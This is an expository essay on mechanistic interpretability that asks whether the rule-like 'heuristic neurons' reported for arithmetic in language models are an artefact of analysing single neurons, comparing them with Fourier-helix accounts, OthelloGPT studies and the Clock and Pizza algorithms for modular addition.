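# Are heuristic neurons in language models an artefact of the unit of analysis?

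## The question and the four units it compares

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. A large language model contains billions of numbers, so researchers divide it into parts and describe what each part does. Different researchers choose different kinds of parts, and the kind they choose is called the unit of analysis.

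Simple arithmetic is a good example of how much depends on the unit of analysis. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in models that complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They describe a "bag of heuristics" with no single algorithm behind it: many neurons each fire for a simple pattern in the numbers, such as a result between 150 and 180, and raise the model's score for matching answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead describe models that place each number on a helix and add two numbers by adding angles. Two models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, appear in both papers.

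The two accounts sound incompatible, but they use different units, and the rules of thumb may be an artefact of how the researcher divided the model. Judging whether they are takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### What a neuron reads and writes

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in the models above, whole numbers up to some limit. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. In symbols, the stream after layer $l$ is

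$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + m^l,$$

where $a^l$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and $m^l$ comes from its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. After the last layer a final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

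Heuristic neurons sit in the MLPs. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B use a plain MLP, which takes the incoming vector $x$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{in}}^\top), \qquad m = zW_{\text{out}}.$$

The vector $z$ holds the hidden activations. In GPT-J it has 16,384 coordinates, against 4,096 for $x$. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and acts on each coordinate separately. The simplest example is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one coordinate $z_i$ together with its weights, which are one row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and one row of $W_{\text{out}}$, called $v_i$. Its activation is large when $x$ points along its row of $W_{\text{in}}$. The MLP's output is the sum $\sum_i z_i v_i$, so each neuron adds $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. For a heuristic neuron of the kind above, the row of $W_{\text{in}}$ matches a direction that is present in $x$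 when the result lies between 150 and 180, and adding $v_i$ makes the tokens for those numbers more likely.

The Llama models use a gated MLP, in which

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}^\top) \circ (xW_{\text{in}}^\top)$$

and $\circ$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each neuron now has two reading vectors, and its activation is a product of two readings. That makes "fires when this pattern is present" a looser description than it is for a plain MLP. The writing side stays the same.

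The coordinates of $z$ can be treated as parts because they belong to a privileged basis. A basis is a set of axes for writing vectors, and it is privileged if the architecture singles it out from the infinitely many alternatives. The residual stream has no privileged basis. If it is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is given the compensating rotation, the model computes the same function with different numbers in every coordinate. The hidden activations do have a privileged basis because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating them before applying $\sigma$ and rotating back afterwards can change the result. For example, a ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the same vector is first rotated by 45°, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1).

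The MLP's output $m$ is added to the residual stream with no nonlinearity acting on its coordinates, so its basis is not privileged, even though $m$ comes from the same block as $z$. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features used the coordinates of $m$, a poor stand-in for neurons, as their baseline.

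The rotation argument is about the residual stream's architecture, and training can still make some axes differ from others. In trained models, a few of the stream's coordinates take extreme values. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to training with the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each coordinate separately.

### Superposition

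A privileged basis encourages meaningful properties of the input to line up with single neurons, but it does not force them to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why they often might not. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. The paper's introductory example arranges five features in two dimensions as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. A feature at strength 1 then registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two, and a ReLU with a small negative offset removes all four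 false readings. This works only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two active at once can produce readings that the network cannot untangle. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that if there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines polysemantic causally, requiring that a neuron activate strongly for two distinct concepts and that interventions on those activations change the behaviour associated with each. The demonstrations of superposition in *Toy Models* come from small networks trained on synthetic data, and the paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

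### Neurons, dictionary features, geometry and weight components

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that interpretability papers call a "feature", including single neurons, directions in activation space and entries in a learned dictionary. A statement about features therefore means little unless the reader knows which object it concerns.

Neurons are already part of the model, so a researcher can test each one without training anything extra. Testing every group of neurons is harder, since $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible groups, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units that causal studies use. The bigger risk is that the information lies along directions that don't correspond to any single neuron or small group of neurons. In that case, analysing individual neurons will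 not be illuminating, according to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026).

Sparse-dictionary features are an attempt to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer list of numbers,

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinearity and the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and offsets $b$ come from training. The training rewards two things: a good reconstruction of $x$ from $f$, and an $f$ with few non-zero entries. Each entry has a direction that goes with it, and that direction is the feature. A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP computes. In both cases the dictionary is something the researcher adds to the model, and its reconstruction leaves an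 error.

A third approach looks for low-dimensional geometry, a subspace of a few dimensions in which the activations trace out a meaningful shape. For numbers the basic ingredient is the Fourier feature, a pair of directions that encode $n$ as $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ for some period $T$. With $T = 10$ the numbers go round a circle once every ten steps, so position on the circle gives the last digit. The helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark combines several such circles with one straight line:

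$$h_a = C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]^\top.$$

Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the token for $a$, and the matrix $C$ maps the shape into it. With four periods, the description uses nine numbers, while the residual stream has thousands.

The Clock algorithm adds numbers by adding their angles on these circles. With $T = 10$, each unit is 36°, so 7 sits at 252° and 5 at 180°. Their sum is 432°, or one full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Longer periods supply the rest of the answer. A network that stores only sines and cosines would need something like the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$ to add the angles, which means multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$.

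These units all divide up activations, which change with every prompt, while weight components divide up the model's weights, which stay fixed. Parameter decomposition writes the weight matrices as sums of simpler components and looks for a set from which the model needs only a few to process any given input. A component might contain part of one neuron's weights or span many neurons, so the method doesn't favour the neuron basis in advance.

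### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

Whichever unit a researcher picks, the same few experiments test whether it matters.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. Nikankin and colleagues run a model on "226 − 68 =" but replace one component's activation with the one recorded on "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls or that of 38 rises, the component carries something the answer depends on. Kantamneni and Tegmark start from a prompt containing the wrong number, insert an activation from the correct prompt, and measure how far the logit of the right answer recovers. This second method tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, but not whether it is necessary.

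Ablation deletes a part by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. The average is usually safer, because the rest of the network may never receive a zero from that part in ordinary use.

Faithfulness uses ablation to score a proposed mechanism as a whole. The researcher keeps the parts in the mechanism, ablates everything else and measures how much of the behaviour survives. If $m(C)$ is the model's score with only the mechanism $C$ intact, $m(M)$ the score of the whole model and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with every part ablated, then

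$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the whole model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.40 and the mechanism alone 0.94. The mechanism's faithfulness is (0.94 − 0.40)/(1.0 − 0.40), or 0.90. Subtracting 0.40 excludes the score that the model gets even when fully ablated.

Faithfulness figures from different papers should be compared with care, because the papers use different scores $m$. Nikankin and colleagues divide the logit of the correct answer by the largest logit. Arora and colleagues, who study grammar, use the difference between the logits of two verb forms. They also report completeness, which applies the same formula after ablating the mechanism and keeping everything else, and is ideally zero. A mechanism with high faithfulness but completeness well above zero is enough to produce the behaviour, but the model can also produce it another way.

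### Three meanings of "artefact"

Choosing a unit already involves a guess about where the computation is organised. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat this choice as an empirical hypothesis and test it against evidence from neighbouring levels. They also separate questions that interpretability papers tend to conflate, such as whether a part matters, what it does and how the parts fit together. The word "artefact" conflates them too, so someone who calls heuristic neurons an artefact could be making any of three claims.

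One possibility is that the neurons do not cause the behaviour. A neuron might fire for results between 150 and 180 because that information is present in the residual stream, while the answer comes from somewhere else. Patching and ablation can test this directly if the controls are good. Ablating the neurons for a rule should harm performance more on prompts that fit the rule than on prompts that do not, and more than ablating an equal number of comparable neurons would. If the harm is the same on all prompts, the neurons may matter, but the rule does not describe what they contribute. A small effect is harder to interpret because later components can partly compensate for a deleted one, as Hu and colleagues point out.

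Even if the neurons are causal, their many rules could be one variable that the neuron basis splits into pieces. For example, ten neurons might all read the same circle of period 10, each with its own preferred angle. The neuron centred on 3 receives $\cos(2\pi(s-3)/10)$, where $s$ is the sum. If it fires only when that value exceeds 0.5, it responds only to sums ending in 2, 3 or 4. A researcher who catalogued these neurons would find ten rules about last digits, though all ten depend on one angle in the plane the neurons read from. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, propose a similar account for Llama-3.1-8B, with separate clusters of neurons for separate Fourier periods.

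To support this claim, a formula with a few parameters should predict the activations of many neurons, and the model should still answer correctly when the predicted values replace the real ones. Changing the angle alone should shift all the neurons together and change the answer to match. Being able to read the angle off the activations is not enough. Evidence would count against the claim if the neurons still followed their rules after ablating the plane, or if the formula's errors affected the answers. Even if the claim passed every test, the explanation would still need the neurons. They perform the only nonlinear step in a plain MLP, so an account of how an MLP turns the angles for $a$ and $b$ into the angle for $a+b$ has to include them.

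The remaining claim accepts that the rules exist but denies that this rules out an algorithm. Take 226 − 68 again. One rule places the result between 150 and 159, and another gives its last digit as 8. Each rule is crude, but only 158 satisfies both, and a set of such rules that covered every range and every last digit would be a correct procedure for subtraction. Whether to call it an algorithm depends on the definition. Nikankin and colleagues have in mind something like the column addition that children learn, and contrast it with memorised rules. Mueller and colleagues use the word for a complete causal graph that explains how a model will generalise, and their definition allows a graph made of many small rules. Searching through one unit can also reveal an algorithm, but it cannot show that no other unit would reveal one.

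Evidence about how the parts combine would help here. If the rules form an unordered bag, their contributions should roughly add up, and disturbing one should not affect the others. If they are steps in a procedure, disturbing an early one should change particular intermediate quantities later on, in a way the researcher can predict. Errors can also help distinguish the two. A procedure that carries digits should fail at carries, whereas a patchwork of rules should fail where the rules that apply are few or weak, and there is no particular reason to expect it to work on numbers outside the range the rules cover.

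## Establishing what the neurons do

Nikankin and colleagues built the case for heuristic neurons in stages. They studied four pretrained models, without fine-tuning: Llama3-8B (their main case), Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They started with whole layers, narrowed the search to single neurons, and then examined what each neuron responds to.

### From whole layers to 200 neurons in each

Every prompt has four tokens: an operand, an operator, a second operand and an equals sign. The operands range from 0 to 300 and the result must fit in one token, so the model has to produce its whole answer in a single step at the equals sign. The researchers used 100 prompts per operator to find the mechanism and another 100 to evaluate it. They kept only prompts the model answers correctly, so they were looking for the mechanism behind right answers.

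Their patching score combines two ratios of probabilities:

$$E = \frac{P^*(r')}{2P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{2P^*(r)} - 1.$$

Here $P$ is the probability before patching and $P^*$ the probability after it. The right answer is $r$ (158 for "226 − 68 ="), and $r'$ is the answer to the prompt that supplied the new activation (38 for "21 + 17 ="). If patching changes nothing, the score is 0. Because the score uses ratios, a small absolute change in probability can have a large effect on it. Raising the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 4.5 to the score, while halving the probability of 158 adds only 0.5. The researchers checked that scoring with logits instead of probabilities picks out the same components.

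The first MLP matters most at the operand and operator positions. Three attention heads then copy the two operands and the operator to the equals sign, one token each. When the researchers stopped the operand and operator positions from receiving information from earlier tokens, the circuit worked as well as before, so each head carries information only about the token it copies. The equals sign is therefore the first position with information about both operands, and the calculation has to happen there. The circuit handles addition, subtraction and division well with six attention heads in total, but needs twenty for multiplication.

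The circuit of MLPs and selected heads has an average faithfulness of 0.96, with the lowest value, 0.90, on multiplication. Faithfulness here is a ratio of logits, not the share of correct answers. A value below 1 means that another token outranks the correct one on some prompts.

To find where the answer first appears, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the model's activations at one layer and position. The probes worked well only at the equals sign and from layer 16 of 32 onwards. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) trained similar probes on the same model, but their accuracy passed 50% only at layer 19, so the starting point depends somewhat on the probe. Both teams analysed the MLPs from layer 16 onwards.

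Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time, and very few had a large effect. They kept the 200 neurons per layer with the largest average effect, roughly 1.5% of each layer, and replaced the others with their average activations. Faithfulness stayed high. This test kept all the neurons in the earlier MLPs, but a separate test found that about 1% of the first MLP's neurons is also enough. On average, two operators share only 54% of the neurons that at least one of them uses, so the researchers made a separate list for each operator, with 3,200 neurons from 16 layers.

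### What a neuron detects and what it writes

Nikankin and colleagues interpret these neurons by treating each MLP as a key-value memory, in which a neuron's reading weights are the key and its writing vector $v_i$ is the value.

They examine the key by plotting the neuron's activation at the equals sign for every pair of operands. A neuron that depends only on the first operand produces stripes parallel to one axis, while one that depends on the sum produces diagonal bands, because all pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. They examine the value with the logit lens, which multiplies $v_i$ by the model's final matrix, ignoring the layers in between. This lists the number tokens that the neuron promotes most.

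The paper calls a heuristic direct if the activation depends on both operands and the value promotes the matching results. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, the one for results between 150 and 180, works this way. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, and its value often doesn't promote plausible results. Neuron 2,956 in layer 16 fires on multiplications whose second operand is below 100 and ends in 1. The tokens it promotes most, such as 844, 848 and 873, have no obvious connection with that condition. The researchers think such neurons supply information to later layers.

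The prompt "226 − 68 =" illustrates these steps. In the first MLP, one neuron fires for numbers greater than 100 and another for numbers ending in 8, so the model marks simple properties of 226 and 68 before it combines them. The attention heads copy both operands to the equals sign, where every late neuron whose pattern fits adds its value. A simplified example shows how these additions can single out 158. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to every number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. (These strengths are invented; the real sum runs over thousands of neurons with unequal strengths.) Then 158 gets a total of 3 and no other number gets more than 2, since 168 and 178 have the wrong remainder and 188 is out of range. The sum favours 158 even though no single neuron computes it. Without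 the remainder neuron, 158 would tie with 168 and 178.

### Matching neurons to rules

Inspecting thousands of plots by eye is impractical, so the researchers looked at some, listed rule types and wrote an algorithm that checks every neuron against every rule.

| Rule type | The neuron fires when | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | intervals of length 10, 30, 50 or 100 (2, 10 or 100 for division) |
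| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves remainder *m* when divided by *n* | *n* from 2 to 9, and 11, 13 and 15 |
| Pattern | an operand or the result matches a three-digit template | for example 1.2, where the dot allows any digit |
| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | one |
| Multi-result | the result is one of a few unrelated numbers | sets of two to four numbers, division only |

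Let $P_H$ be the set of prompts that fit a rule $H$, and let $k$ be their number. The algorithm ranks all prompts by the neuron's activation and takes the top $k$, called $T_k$. If the rule is a direct heuristic, it first multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's value gives to the right answer, so that the ranking reflects how much the neuron helps. The score is the overlap

$$s = \frac{|P_H \cap T_k|}{k},$$

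and the neuron receives the label if $s$ is at least 0.6. For instance, 4,216 subtraction prompts have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron earns that label if at least 2,530 of its 4,216 strongest prompts are among them.

The algorithm tests every rule separately, so one neuron can have several labels. It found at least one label for 91% of the 3,200 neurons per operator. The researchers inspected the remaining neurons by hand and couldn't identify clear patterns either.

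### Deleting the labelled neurons

A neuron's label describes when it fires but doesn't prove that it matters in those cases. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 correctly answered prompts that fit each rule and 100 that didn't, then set every neuron labelled with that rule to zero. On average, accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit the rule, dropping 29 percentage points from 95%.

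More than two thirds of the answers therefore stayed correct without a rule that was supposed to help produce them. The researchers say this is because neurons with a given label don't fire on every prompt that fits it, and because each prompt fits several rules. A partial loss would also be expected if a single algorithm were spread over many neurons. That possibility is easier to examine in small networks whose algorithm is known.

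They also ran the experiment starting from a prompt. They listed the rules that the prompt fits, deleted the neurons with the highest matching scores for those rules, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random neurons whose labels don't fit. Deleting the fitting neurons did much more harm in all four models. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

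These results rule out the simplest version of the artefact objection, that the neurons merely reflect information the model doesn't use. They are weaker evidence that the labels are the right descriptions. A neuron whose label fits the prompt tends to fire strongly on it, while a control neuron whose label doesn't fit is more likely to be inactive. Any other description that predicted the neurons' firing equally well, such as a preferred angle on a circle, would select much the same neurons, and ablating them would cause much the same damage.

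The researchers also compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrect prompts had more associated heuristic neurons on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model failed because too few rules covered those prompts. However, the total amount by which these neurons raised the logit of the right answer was slightly lower on incorrect prompts. The paper concludes that the rules fail because they promote the right answer too weakly. But other mechanisms that work through the same neurons should also promote the right answer less strongly when the model gets it wrong, so this finding doesn't favour a bag of heuristics over them.

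The researchers examined public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps, to see whether the heuristics had replaced some earlier mechanism. They found that the final set of heuristic neurons builds up gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons that keep their label to the end of training account for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Deleting the neurons that fit a prompt lowers accuracy at every checkpoint, so there is no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier mechanism.

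However, Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on prompts of this form, and GPT-J gets 23% and 9%. Since the analysis keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly, its subtraction results for these models describe a small and possibly unusual group of prompts. This weakens the comparison with the number helix, because these are the two models that appear in both papers.

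### The same neurons in words and code

If the heuristic neurons are a real part of the model's arithmetic, the model should also use them when the same calculation is written as a word problem or a line of Python. Naganna and colleagues tested this on three Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons separately for symbolic prompts, code and word problems, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. For addition in the 8-billion-parameter model, this left 784 neurons.

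The shared neurons account for most of what the late MLP layers contribute to addition and subtraction. When the researchers averaged out all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, faithfulness approached that of the full model once they drew the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Deleting the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while deleting equally many random neurons had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout.

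They then looked for calculations that the model solves in one format but gets wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Using shared neurons from about the top 50 per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. It corrected 80–85% for multiplication, and copying random neurons corrected almost none. In the successful run, the model had already worked out the answer to the same problem, and the copied activations come from layers where probes can increasingly read that answer. The repair therefore confirms that these neurons carry the answer towards the output in every format, but it doesn't show what rule each neuron follows.

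The labels were much less stable than the neurons. Under the matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of rule families in all three formats, averaged over the four operators. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the others. This is well above chance, since shuffling the labels gives about 5% for addition. Many of the mismatches are also partial, and the families a neuron receives in two formats overlap by 75% on average. Some neurons may behave differently in code, where the residual stream contains other information. But a neuron whose score moves from 0.62 to 0.58 also loses a label, though its behaviour hardly changes, and exact agreement does not distinguish these cases. Only 594 of the 784 shared addition neurons received any label.

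The kinds of label matter for the claim that many rules are fragments of one variable. If neurons respond to an angle on a circle, their rules should repeat at regular intervals as the sum grows. For addition in the symbolic format, Naganna and colleagues counted 2,304 labels, of which 1,404 (61%) are either result patterns (808) or result-modulo rules (596).

Only some of them are periodic under the definitions in the table above. A modulo rule is always periodic, with period $n$. A result pattern is periodic only if it allows any hundreds digit. The template "..8" repeats every 10 and ".64" repeats every 100, but "1.2" matches only the numbers from 102 to 192 that end in 2, and "1.." is the range from 100 to 199. The published counts don't separate the periodic patterns from the others, so the periodic share lies between 26% and 61%. The 387 result ranges and the 491 labels that concern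 operands are not periodic in the sum. A single circle could not account for the whole collection, though several circles and a linear direction might account for much of it.

### Othello

OthelloGPT provides a second case in which neurons look like a bag of heuristics. It is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learns to predict legal moves from sequences of random legal moves. In the board game Othello, a move is legal if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

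Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found a neuron in layer 1 that fires when the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is crude because the neuron fires even if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule also doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

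They also counted 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal. For 75.2% of these, they found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each detect patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99 (the score accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Their best guess was that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also learns a succinct algorithm.

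The same network is much simpler to describe in terms of directions in the residual stream. Earlier researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes succeeded, but linear ones reached only about 75% accuracy. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes reached 99%. The network's representation of the board had looked nonlinear because the earlier probes were trained to predict the discs' colours.

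Nanda and colleagues then changed the model's record of the board by adding these directions to the residual stream. The model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change. The board doesn't fully explain the predictions, since in the second half of the game the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Changing the recorded board still changes the predicted moves in that half, so the model may combine several ways of predicting moves.

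The linear board representation and the heuristic neurons are compatible, because the neurons read from the board directions and write to them. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation using at most four successive tests of the board state. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Trees that used readings along the board directions in place of the true board did about as well, so the neurons' rules can be written in terms of the linear representation.

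Singh and colleagues then replaced the activations of the well-described neurons with the values their trees predicted. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas setting the same neurons to their average activations sharply reduced its accuracy. Substituting predicted activations is a more demanding test than deleting the neurons, because the predictions have to be good enough for the model to keep working.

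They also deleted the neurons for one pattern to check whether the damage was specific. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, against 0.76% where a different pattern did. The effect is selective but far from complete, and they suspect other mechanisms that the trees miss. They also acknowledge that they assumed individual neurons were the right unit to study, since some computations may involve groups of neurons that only make sense together.

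A stricter experiment gave a negative result. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) matched neurons to rules about which discs a move flips. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and averaged out the rest. This reproduced the model's record of flipped discs no better than averaging out every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons remained. Maar calls this mild evidence against neurons that follow interpretable rules, but notes that the rule set was narrow and the code may contain a bug.

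Even if every neuron follows a local rule, there may still be an algorithm. A reader's comment under Lin and colleagues' post makes this point with a standard circuit for adding binary numbers in parallel. Such a circuit can compute the carry into position $k$ directly from the digits $x$ and $y$:

$$c_k = \bigvee_{i<k}\Big(x_i \wedge y_i \wedge \bigwedge_{i<j<k}(x_j \vee y_j)\Big).$$

There is a carry if both digits are 1 at some earlier position and every position in between passes the carry along. Each part of the circuit checks a simple local condition. One short formula generates all of these checks, though they would look unrelated to someone who examined the parts one by one. The comment proposes that a set of heuristics counts as an algorithm if a short description like this generates it.

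OthelloGPT partly fits that proposal. The rules of the game generate all 1,036 patterns, but the A4 neuron doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, which suggests that the model didn't learn its rules from one template. Another commenter doubts that a transformer of this size could do much better, because updating the board move by move can take 60 steps in sequence and the model has eight layers.

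### What the labels leave open

For arithmetic, the weakest step is going from a plot to a label. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the rule types and that the model's own abstractions may differ. One of their examples, neuron 1,647 in layer 29, is labelled "result divisible by 8" for subtraction. The ten tokens it promotes most, including 192, 384, 288 and 576, are all divisible by 16. The list of rules has no entry for 16, so the label is the nearest available one. The neuron is also hard to explain with an account based on last digits, because a number's last one or two digits don't determine whether it is divisible by 16.

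The threshold of 0.6 is also a compromise. The researchers had no known correct labels, so they estimated by hand how many false matches and missed matches each threshold produced. The same threshold is strict for some rules and lenient for others. About 9% of subtraction prompts have a result from 150 to 180, so a neuron with no preference would score about 0.09 for that rule. But 56% have a result from 0 to 100, so the same neuron would score 0.56 for that range, just short of a label. For division, results from 0 to 100 cover 99.7% of prompts, so any neuron would pass. One of the paper's example neurons has this label. Another division neuron has no label, which suggests that the code filters out such cases with a step missing from the published algorithm.

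Several labels can also describe one simple preference. Neuron 9,208 in layer 31 has three labels for addition: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and a tens digit of 5. Its ten most promoted tokens are the numbers from 250 to 259. A single peak around these numbers would describe the neuron better than three rules. The tens-digit label is periodic, but nothing in these tokens suggests that the neuron is periodic too. Its neighbour, neuron 2,919, has the labels ".6." and ".64". Its top ten tokens, which include 63, 163, 263, 363 and 464, all end in 63 or 64, as they would if the neuron preferred one position in a cycle of 100.

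## Checking the method on small networks whose algorithm can be worked out

Nobody knows in advance how Llama does arithmetic, so researchers can't check a neuron's label against a known algorithm. Very small networks trained on a single task are easier to work out completely, and researchers can then see what each neuron does in the algorithm.

The most studied task is modular addition, which works like a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3 because the count starts again after 12. The networks below add modulo a prime $p$, usually 59 or 113. The task has no carries, and $p$ is small enough for a researcher to run every possible input.

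### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network memorised those pairs early and only much later began to get the other pairs right, a delayed jump known as grokking. The researchers then worked out what the final network computes.

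The network stores each number $a$ as Fourier features, $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. Adding two angles takes the cosine identity given earlier and a matching one for sines:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

On the 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 for the sum of these angles, which corresponds to 90°, or 3 o'clock.

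The network still has to turn this angle into an answer. It gives each candidate $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc.$$

For a given $c$, the values $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants that the final weights can store, so this step is linear. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other, but with $p = 113$ the closest wrong answers score about 0.998. The network separates them from the right answer by adding the scores from five frequencies. Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

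Several tests support this account. A sum of five such cosines explains 95% of the variation in the logits. The weights from the neurons to the logits are almost entirely made up of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten matching directions in the neurons' activations, the loss (the error that training minimises) fell by half. The network did worse than uniform guessing when they removed only those ten directions.

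The single neurons are orderly too. For 433 of the 512, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing all 433 activations with the values from their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Singh and colleagues made the same kind of substitution in OthelloGPT, but here the formulas for hundreds of neurons share five frequencies.

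The analysis showed that $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ are present in the neurons' activations, but it didn't explain how neurons that can only add and rectify compute them.

### The Pizza algorithm

Part of the multiplication can happen before the MLP, because an attention head multiplies information from one token by a weight that can depend on another token. To test what happens without this option, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers with $p = 59$, one ordinary and one with its attention weights fixed at a constant. Both reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but the one with fixed attention used a different algorithm.

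Fixed attention can only add the two embeddings together. The midpoint of two points on the circle is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a+b$. For 10 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is at 225°, and doubling that gives 450°, or 90°, which is 3 o'clock again. If the factor $\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}$ is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, 180° away, but doubling the angle turns that 180° into a full circle, so the answer doesn't change.

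The network can double an angle with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The resulting score for $c$ is

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If they are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre and the factor is zero. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though their sums differ.

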